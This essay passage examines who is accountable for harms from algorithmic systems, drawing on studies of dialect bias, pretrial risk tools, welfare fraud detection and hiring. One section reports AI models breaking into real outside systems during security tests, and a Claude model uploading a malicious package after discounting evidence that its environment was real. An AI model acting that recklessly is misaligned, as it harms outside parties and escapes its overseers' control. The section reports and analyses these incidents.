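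Later studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one dialect or one generation of models. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers judge replies to ten varieties of English. The speakers rated replies to the non-standard varieties as more demeaning and condescending. When the researchers asked for replies in the user's own variety, GPT-4 understood more than the older GPT-3.5, but it also stereotyped more. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found similar prejudice in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. In that study, though, explicitly describing someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than quoting their dialect. Developers had apparently trained models to be careful about race but not about dialects in general.

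Anthropic has described a similar weakness in its own methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of its model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer can therefore train a model to treat people equally, see it pass the relevant tests, and still release one that treats them unequally in situations no one tested.

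Designers have a better excuse here than with advertising. They did not intend the prejudice, few of them would have thought of testing for it in 2020, and no known training method reliably removes it. But they chose to train on text written by people in a prejudiced society, and they have had a published test for the prejudice since 2024. Even if developers can't remove it, they and their customers can decide where not to use the model. An employer, for example, can stop a model from ranking applicants by their cover letters without understanding how it works.

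### When a model "goes rogue"

In 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, several newspapers wrote that OpenAI's models had gone "rogue". In Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*, Eryk Salvaggio objects that such headlines leave out the people who made the break-in possible. He writes that the developers "trained a model to find exploits and then acted surprised that it found them". OpenAI had trained the model in cybersecurity, removed its security blocks and tested it on a machine with a live network connection.

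He calls this way of writing "the system from nowhere", because it treats AI as a force that emerged by itself. He thinks it helps companies by hiding poor security and making their products sound impressive. He would first ask which human decisions optimised the model to do what it did. If executives encourage talk of rogue models to avoid that question, they are laundering their agency.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents that summer partly supports Salvaggio. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Without the human mistake, the models' actions would not have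 affected anyone outside the company.

But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment in these cases. An explanation has to include this behaviour as well as what engineers did, because a model that took the evidence seriously would have stopped, even on the same misconfigured network. If Anthropic had repaired only the network, the models could still have acted recklessly when connected to something else.

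Salvaggio writes that a model's point of view accumulates through its engineers' decisions. Those decisions do cause it, but engineers can make a thousand decisions without choosing the result, as the dialect studies show. This doesn't make Anthropic less responsible. It trained the models and ran the tests, and it could have prevented the break-ins by checking the connection or by training the models to be more careful. Explaining the break-ins as learned behaviour implies that Anthropic didn't intend them, and perhaps didn't foresee them the first time. But once a company has published an assessment of the problem, it can hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable.

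### Objects as actors

Some sociologists would question the effort to move agency from systems back to people. Actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, treats objects as actors on principle. Latour counts anything that changes a situation as an actor. In a 1986 study, Callon described scallops off the coast of Brittany as actors alongside the fishermen and the marine biologists, because the biologists' plan to farm them depended on whether the larvae would attach to collectors.

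One of Latour's examples is the speed bump. A sign asks drivers to slow down for other people's safety, but a bump makes them slow down to avoid damaging their cars. Engineers have delegated a police officer's job to the bump, which applies to every driver at all hours. Latour would say that the engineers' wishes alone don't explain the slower traffic, because the bump is what made those wishes effective. He made a similar point about guns. A shooting depends on both the person who fires and the gun, which changes what that person can do and may want to do. The slogan "guns kill people" leaves out the person, and the reply "people kill people" leaves out the gun's effect on them.

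By this standard, "the algorithm decided" isn't a mistake just because its subject is software. Judge Babler said the COMPAS score probably added six months to Paul Zilly's original prison sentence, so the score was an actor. Critics who explain outcomes only by what humans do would find it hard to account for the extra six months.

However, an actor in Latour's sense need only cause something. He didn't think that speed bumps have intentions, and his argument gives no reason to say that a risk score foresaw a sentence or could have chosen to prevent it. Critics of technodeterminism can accept that software acts in his sense and still ask who intended, foresaw or could have prevented the harm. Tracing what people delegate to objects also helps these critics, because it leads back to whoever ordered the speed bump and chose the street for it.

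The theory is less useful for deciding who should answer for a harm. In 1993 Langdon Winner complained that sociologists of technology, including Latour and Callon, paid too little attention to people who had no say in a design and to how it affected them. An actor-network account of Zilly's sentence could describe the score, the company, the judge and the plea deal without ranking them, but a lawyer appealing against the sentence would have to rank them because only a judge can shorten it.

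## Research methods that bring the decision-makers back in

To explain an unequal system, researchers have to find the people who could have decided differently. Statistical methods can do only part of this. Multiverse analysis shows how much designers could have changed, welfare weights show whom a set of decisions favours, and word counts show whom authors name. To learn who made a decision and why, researchers have to study the people involved, who often have more power than the researchers and can refuse to take part.

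### Scoring the judges

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to research powerful people and institutions as well as the people they govern. In *Studying up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) argued that fairness researchers should do the same, and applied the approach to pretrial detention.

Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was working with a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend which defendants to release. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts how community organisers persuaded her that modelling defendants' behaviour at all would make the team complicit in a wider injustice. In AAC&U's *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal*, she recalls them saying, "We don't want you to do more fancy work on de-biasing." They urged her to study judges instead.

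The team kept the usual technique and changed whose behaviour it predicted.

| | Usual pretrial tool | The team's model |
|---|---|---|
| Person scored | Defendant | Judge |
| Outcome predicted | "Failure to Appear", a missed court date | "Failure to Adhere", a bail decision that keeps someone in jail for more than 48 hours |
| Source of personal details | The courts | The researchers' own web searches |

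*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* explains the 48-hour cutoff. In the jurisdiction studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review it if the defendant was still in jail 24 hours later. The team therefore treated anyone still held after 48 hours on a bond they couldn't afford as someone whom a judge had detained without due process. They combined court records with judges' ages, marital status and education, used a statistical test to pick the most predictive of these facts, and compared three types of model.

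The best model had an AUC of 79 per cent. This means that, given one randomly chosen bail decision that led to a long detention and one that didn't, the model would assign the first a higher risk 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team compared this with 66.4 per cent for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants. The two tools predict different outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that one is better built. The team also cited COMPAS's 65 per cent accuracy, but accuracy is a different measure from AUC.

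MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the model a "speculative project", and it works better as a provocation than as evidence about any particular judge. Anyone who thinks it unfair to score a judge by age and marital status has to explain why courts may score defendants that way. But the outcome the model predicts is a proxy, much as cost was in the care-management tool, because a judge might have reviewed a bond on time and had a lawful reason to keep it. A score also can't show whether a judge acted from prejudice, caution or habit.

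Researchers who observe or talk to judges can better understand their reasons. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania's courts, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing risk tool that the state introduced in 2020. The study argues that individual judges' distrust of such tools can't explain this. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concern for their own legitimacy influences judges in pretrial hearings. Their legitimacy can suffer if they rely on a score that misrepresents someone's risk.

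### Asking engineers what their job includes

Interviews can also show where developers think their responsibility ends. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Most interviews lasted about an hour. They wrote a memo after each one and met weekly to compare themes.

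The engineers readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. Whom they had in mind depended on where they worked in the supply chain:

- One engineer near the start of the chain compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".
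- In the middle, an engineer had assembled a translation demo from existing parts. He took no full responsibility for the framework because others had written it, and expected the next engineer to know about biased translations. Final responsibility, he said, lay with the client who deployed the service.
- Near the end, a technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with users. This let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

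Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, which means dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s for good reasons, but the habit can lead them to ignore other people's customers as well as the details of other people's code. The engineers also often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. The translation engineer, for instance, said that his data "was taken from official available sources". To Widder and Nafus, he seemed to be describing the job as he saw it rather than making excuses.

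This evidence bears directly on the charge of technodeterminism because the people who build systems themselves leave out the human subject when they speak. It doesn't show that the wording caused anyone to neglect a harm. Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts, and all but one of the 27 were men. Interviews also record what people think they could have changed, which may be less than they actually could have. Fieldwork partly corrects for this last problem. Passi and Barocas saw CarCorp's target change several times, which a manager interviewed a year later might have remembered as a single decision.

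Interviews with engineers can also leave out their superiors. Erhardt Graeff, who teaches computing at Olin College, told AAC&U that he believes companies deliberately leave some design decisions to junior staff for legal protection. If he is right, a researcher who asks who chose a target will correctly identify a junior employee but miss the more senior people responsible. The researcher would also need to ask who had the authority to overrule that employee.

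*No One to Blame* (2026) lists the problem of many hands as one of nine kinds of condition that prevent accountability for AI. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) attributes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains partly to poor record-keeping. This suggests that better records could make it easier to establish accountability in some of these cases.

### Reading a public agency's emails

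Emails written at the time let researchers study decisions without relying on anyone's memory. For *The Politics of AI Systems are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains*, Gansky (2025) used public records requests to obtain more than 1,500 pages of emails from mid-2017 to the end of 2020. They record dealings between a consortium of transport planners in Portland, Oregon, and Replica, a start-up that began inside Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. Replica used phone location and other data to build an artificial population whose journeys were supposed to match those of real residents without exposing anyone.

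From the emails, Gansky could reconstruct who asked for what and who refused:

1. In 2018 Nick Bowden of Replica listed the company's data sources, including phone companies, consumer marketing data and Google. Eliot Rose, who led for the planners, later noticed that Bowden had told a broadcaster that Replica used no Google data, and asked him to clarify.
2. On New Year's Eve, Bowden sent a document that described the data in general terms and said that people had consented to its collection. It named no suppliers, because Replica had signed confidentiality agreements with them.
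3. Replica would share only a summary of an independent privacy audit. The planners responded by negotiating a right to test whether they could identify real people in the simulated data.
4. In September 2019 both sides signed acceptance criteria. The planners had kept back some of their own travel data, and Replica's figures had to match it within agreed limits.
5. The model failed. In July 2020 Replica proposed changing the criteria, and the planners moved to end the contract instead.

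Replica partly blamed the planners for the failure, saying they had supplied too little data. Rose replied that the company had raised this only in March 2020, after it had lost track of some of the data they sent. He also complained that Replica had changed its data sources without telling the planners, which invalidated most of their demographic tests. He had asked where the phones' owners lived and worked, to check that the simulation adequately represented communities of colour and rural residents, but Replica hadn't provided that information.

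The correspondence is unusually good evidence because it shows what the planners knew before they had any reason to defend themselves. But it reveals much more about the buyer than the seller. Public employees have to release their emails, while Replica's internal messages stayed private. Bowden asked for heavy redactions even to the emails that Gansky and local journalists could request. The emails also leave out anything settled by phone. Gansky can document that Replica refused to name its suppliers, but can't say whether the company was hiding a problem or protecting its business.

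Officials can ask about the people behind a system and still not find out, a possibility that critics of technodeterminism tend to overlook. The Portland planners asked for years and didn't learn where the data came from.

### Tracing a dataset's history

Engineers who use a dataset can inherit decisions made by people they have never met. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose studying these inherited decisions through "genealogies" of benchmark datasets, the standard collections on which researchers train and compare models. They borrow the term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for histories of practices that people have come to take for granted.

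| Question about the dataset | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| How do its creators describe and justify their choices? | Read the dataset and its documentation closely |
| How did it come to exist? | Study its history and interview its creators and others who worked on it |
| How did it become a standard? | Trace citations, institutions and research habits |
| How do people make such datasets now? | Observe them at work in major computer science centres |

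For the facial recognition project in Sofia, a researcher could use genealogy to trace the client's odd list of ethnic categories back to the earliest dataset that used it. The researcher could then ask that dataset's creators why they had put Korean and Japanese faces in separate categories but had no category for people from the Middle East.

Denton and colleagues warn that the negotiations and assumptions behind a dataset often leave no archival record, so they also want researchers to observe people making new datasets. Their short paper proposes a research programme but reports no completed history, so it can't show how often such histories succeed. A genealogy also explains where a category came from without excusing whoever reused it, since the Sofia client, for example, could have changed the list before sending it.

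### Writing decisions down, and what that does to people

Developers could save historians much of this work by recording the reasons for their decisions as they make them. Datasheets describe how people collected a dataset, and model cards describe what a model is for and how well it performs. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed "reward reports", in which developers state what a system is supposed to optimise and why. Developers would update these reports as the system changes.

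A useful report on the care-management tool would have recorded that the manufacturer chose to predict total cost, who approved this and when, and whether anyone had considered predicting chronic illness instead. It would also have described what evidence would make the company reconsider, such as a difference in health between black and white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues could then have checked the company's reasoning as well as its results.

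Organisations keep many records about their algorithmic systems, but often not of design decisions. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use such systems. Eighty-seven per cent said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. When asked what records people had kept while building it, nine respondents mentioned the design or concept and only one mentioned data sources. Those answers were optional, so the true numbers are probably higher. Performance was a much more common concern, with 74 per cent saying their organisation kept records to monitor or improve it.

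Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records *from* a system, such as a log of its scores, and records *about* it, such as the reasons for buying it. A researcher needs the log to find out what happened to an applicant, and the reasons to find out who decided that it should happen. Software can't record those reasons automatically.

Keeping records also changes how people behave. Chappidi and colleagues build on the work of Philip Agre, who argued in the 1990s that organisations have to rearrange an activity before computers can track it, and that people then adapt to the tracking. For example, some employers count how often staff swipe into the office, and some staff respond by swiping in, having a coffee and leaving. Amazon reportedly responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

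Fifty-eight of the 100 respondents said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. Some staff became more careful. But 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and 16 said their organisation had to record information it would rather not. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then reversing them after the audit.

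The respondents came from an online survey platform, mostly had five years' experience or less, and were reporting on their own workplaces. They were describing records of every sort, including customer orders, so some of the resistance was probably to extra paperwork or surveillance. Even so, the survey is a reason to be careful with decision records. A product manager who knows that a regulator will read the box marked "reasons" may ask a lawyer to fill it in. Researchers should therefore compare the formal record with drafts and emails from before the decision, when people were still arguing about it.

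Requiring more documentation may also put the heaviest burden on the wrong people. A junior data scientist can easily record which models she tried, but not why the board wanted the product. A useful rule would require whoever approves an objective to sign a statement of the reasons for it.

### Studying the whole bureaucracy

Each of these methods examines one part of an organisation, but Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole. He uses the term "algorithmic bureaucracy" for an organisation that makes decisions partly with software. He means "bureaucracy" neutrally, applies it to companies as well as governments, and divides the work of these organisations into three levels.

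| Level | Without algorithms | With algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Officials work them out while making policy, and seldom state them | Someone has to state them explicitly |
| Policies | Officials rank categories of people or cases | Software applies a model, written rules or both |
| Individual decisions | Front-line staff decide | Staff and software decide together |

In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators learn how much they value speed or accuracy by choosing between a few policies, rather than settling their values first and then finding the best policy. A machine learning model needs a target before it can produce anything, so someone has to decide what matters earlier and more precisely than officials are used to. Narayanan worries that the most persistent party will then get its way, or that technologists will choose whatever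 is easiest to predict. His example is organ transplants, where the shift to algorithms has favoured getting the most benefit from each organ over other moral considerations, apparently without much public debate.

He wants researchers to compare policy options that a fairness test leaves out. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone, and that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. An audit that compared error rates between groups would not have reached that conclusion. Researchers can also ask whether an agency should buy a better model at all. If a city could spend $200,000 on a better model or on 100 more places in a $2,000 training course, the extra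 places might help more people than better selection would.

To study individual decisions, researchers have to watch what staff do. Narayanan cites evidence that front-line officials sometimes change the information they enter into a system to get the result they consider just. A researcher with only the software's logs would see a consistent policy and miss the officials working around it.

The method uses documents about goals, data on costs and outcomes, and observations of staff, and should allow researchers to compare possible reforms. It is by far the most demanding of these methods, and Narayanan offers a research agenda, not a finished study of one organisation. He acknowledges that cost-benefit analysis also contains hidden value judgements, because someone has to decide what a night in jail is worth.

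### Amsterdam's fair fraud detector

Amsterdam is an unusually good case for testing whether studying all three levels reveals anything extra. In 2021, the whole Dutch cabinet resigned, in part because an automated system had accused families of welfare fraud without giving them a proper appeal. That year, Amsterdam began trying to show that a city could detect welfare fraud fairly.

Amsterdam's Smart Check system assessed people applying for welfare. *The Limits of Ethical AI* (Lighthouse Reports) and *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describe how the city followed much of the field's advice. It spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, consulted academics, repeatedly tested the system for bias and asked welfare recipients for feedback. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the model when tests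 revealed bias. It then tried the model on real applications, found that some biases remained, including one against women, and scrapped it.

At the level of values, officials believed they could prevent fraud and protect citizens' rights at the same time. At the level of policy, they tested and revised the model until it looked fit for a pilot. Only the pilot, which involved real applicants, showed that the model was neither fair nor effective enough. This supports Narayanan's view that a model's statistics are a poor guide to what happens once an organisation uses it.

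But the city learned this by measuring bias again. Conventional fairness testing gave officials a reason to stop, which counts against the idea that such testing merely distracts people from the real decisions. The testing made a difference because the officials had not committed to using the model regardless of the results.

A full study of Amsterdam's bureaucracy would still have to cover what caseworkers did with applicants the model flagged, how long investigations delayed payments, and why the city wanted to look for fraud among applicants. The last question matters most to critics of technodeterminism, because the city could have spent the same money finding people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

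Reporters could ask such questions because the city invited Lighthouse Reports to watch and, after a public records request, released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real people. A city this open is probably more careful than most, so its failure suggests that others would find the task at least as hard. It is weaker evidence of how often less careful organisations notice their failures.

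### Letting affected people choose the objective

Amsterdam's welfare recipients gave feedback on the system's design, a common form of participation that usually doesn't change the system's objective. SSRC's *Just Design* recommends participatory and co-design methods, in which designers work with the people a system will affect, because they bring out a wider range of voices and concerns. Organisers provide time, information and preferably pay, and participants discuss what they want. The result is a set of requirements, which may not be binding.

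Portland's emails show how planners can hear concerns and then set them aside. At a public hearing in early 2019, residents asked whether the city was endorsing the use of phone data that people felt companies had collected without adequate consent. Rose had already called consent "a real concern" in an email to colleagues, but thought it was "out of the league of local governments". He also suggested meeting advocacy groups to "get out in front of their concerns". The planners signed the contract that spring, although they had only Replica's word that people had consented. They weren't indifferent, but residents had no power to delay the purchase until someone could check the company's claim.

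Barabas's community partners had more influence because she needed their cooperation. They could refuse to take part in another study of defendants, which let them change what the researchers tried to predict. People outside a formal consultation may also have more influence than those inside it. Sidewalk Labs created Replica to support its plans for a district of Toronto, but Gansky notes that Replica turned to American cities after public criticism of the Toronto project grew.

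Developers can also refuse to build a system. Students at Olin College had agreed to build software that would search the web for victims of human trafficking, but dropped the project when they realised they would have no say over whom their partner targeted or whether it shared the data with the police. A company can usually replace a single developer who refuses, so refusal works better when a whole team takes part.

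To judge whether participation is real, a researcher can list every request from participants, note whether it concerned the system's objective or a detail, and find out who accepted or rejected it. Suppose a panel makes 20 requests about a benefits system. If officials accept 15 about the wording of letters and reject all five about whether to look for fraud, the 75 per cent acceptance rate would be misleading, because the panel changed nothing about the system's objective.

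### One hiring tool, ten questions

A hypothetical hiring tool shows how the methods fit together. A software company called Calder sells it to Fenmore, a supermarket chain. Calder trained the tool on data about 40,000 former Fenmore employees to predict whether an applicant will stay for at least a year. Fenmore interviews everyone who scores 70 or more out of 100. In the first year, 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women reach that score.

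A headline might say that the algorithm prefers men. A researcher who wants to know where the 12-point gap came from could ask:

| Question | Who could answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Fenmore want to predict who would stay? | Fenmore's head of personnel | Budget papers and emails from before the purchase |
| Why a year, and not three months? | Calder's product manager | Early drafts of the specification |
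| Who is missing from the 40,000 records? | Calder's data team and Fenmore's payroll staff | The dataset's history and the data-sharing contract |
| What other models did Calder try? | Calder's lead data scientist | Training logs, with results for men and women |
| Does the score predict who stays? | An independent auditor | Outcomes for some people hired regardless of their score |
| Who knew about the gap, and when? | Calder's testers and senior managers | Dated test reports and lists of who received them |
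| Who set the cut-off at 70? | Fenmore's recruitment manager | The software's default setting and a log of changes |
| What do recruiters do with a score of 69? | Recruiters and shop managers | Observation and records of exceptions |
| Why do women leave sooner? | Former employees and Fenmore's head of operations | Exit interviews and shift schedules |
| What can a rejected applicant do about it? | Rejected applicants and Fenmore's personnel staff | Complaints, replies and changed decisions |

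Some answers will conflict. Calder may say its customers choose their own cut-off, while Fenmore says it followed Calder's advice. Researchers may be able to resolve this by checking the log. If the software arrived with the cut-off at 70 and nobody at Fenmore ever opened the settings page, Calder effectively chose the cut-off, though Fenmore could have changed it.

The question about validity deserves more attention than it usually gets. Fenmore couldn't answer it with a bias audit. Its ordinary records wouldn't be enough either, because they don't show how long the people it rejected would have stayed. To find out, the company would have to hire some of the applicants it would normally reject and record how long they stay.

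Interviews with former employees might reveal that Fenmore's managers change shifts at two days' notice, and that mothers leave because they can't arrange child care in time. The researcher can then work out what each person could have done about the gap. Suppose that predicting three months instead of a year reduces the gap from 12 points to 7, while lowering the cut-off to 60 reduces it only to 10. Calder's product manager could have made the first change and Fenmore's recruitment manager the second. Nobody can estimate the effect of stable shifts from old records, because no shop has had them, but the head of operations could try them in 20 shops for a year. If mothers there stayed as long as everyone else, the largest part of the problem would lie with the head of operations, who had never seen the software.

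A researcher who began by looking for a biased designer might have missed the shift schedule. But the schedule alone would not have shown that Calder could have removed five points by choosing another target.

### Getting companies to answer

Fenmore and Calder could refuse to answer nearly all of these questions. Calder might claim its training logs as trade secrets and route its bias tests through lawyers, as Workday did. Its suppliers could be just as secretive. Gansky notes that if one company in a supply chain conceals what it depends on, it also conceals everything further up the chain. Governments can be equally unhelpful. Barabas's team had its court records only because of an earlier study of judges' bail decisions. The state had paused that study because it considered questions about judges too politically risky.

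Researchers who can't reach the designers often study the outputs instead. In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) wrote that the ideal way to evaluate Google's reverse image search would be to study its designers, engineers and owners, but the system was too opaque for this. They fed it 48,200 images of people, in two versions of each photograph, and recorded the label it gave each one. The labels more often described white men by character and status, and women and people of other races by appearance. The researchers also submitted photographs of powerful people in the technology industry, to prompt those people to reflect on how the system portrays others.

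To connect these labels with Google's staff, they relied on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory that people reproduce the culture that formed them, and treated the algorithm as if it were such a person. Their stated aim was to study up, but secrecy led them back to studying the system. Their audit is good evidence of what the search engine did in 2021, but it can't show whether a stereotype came from a manager's decision, an engineer's oversight or the pictures on the web.

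The other ways to get access to decision-makers all have drawbacks. A researcher who takes a job at a company, as one did at CarCorp, sees decisions being made but depends on the company's permission. Lawsuits can force disclosure, but only to the people suing and only after years of argument. Records requests cover public agencies and their correspondence with vendors, so researchers know more about welfare offices and transport planners than about lenders or supermarkets. Published research on decision-makers is therefore likely to over-represent governments and unusually open companies, and a reader who took it at face value might conclude that public officials are the main problem.

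Customers have an advantage that researchers lack, because a vendor wants their money. Before paying, Fenmore could require Calder to hand over its decision records, let an auditor test the scores, and report any change in its data. Portland's planners never got Replica to name its suppliers, but they had written a test into the contract before they saw the model, so they could leave when the model failed it.
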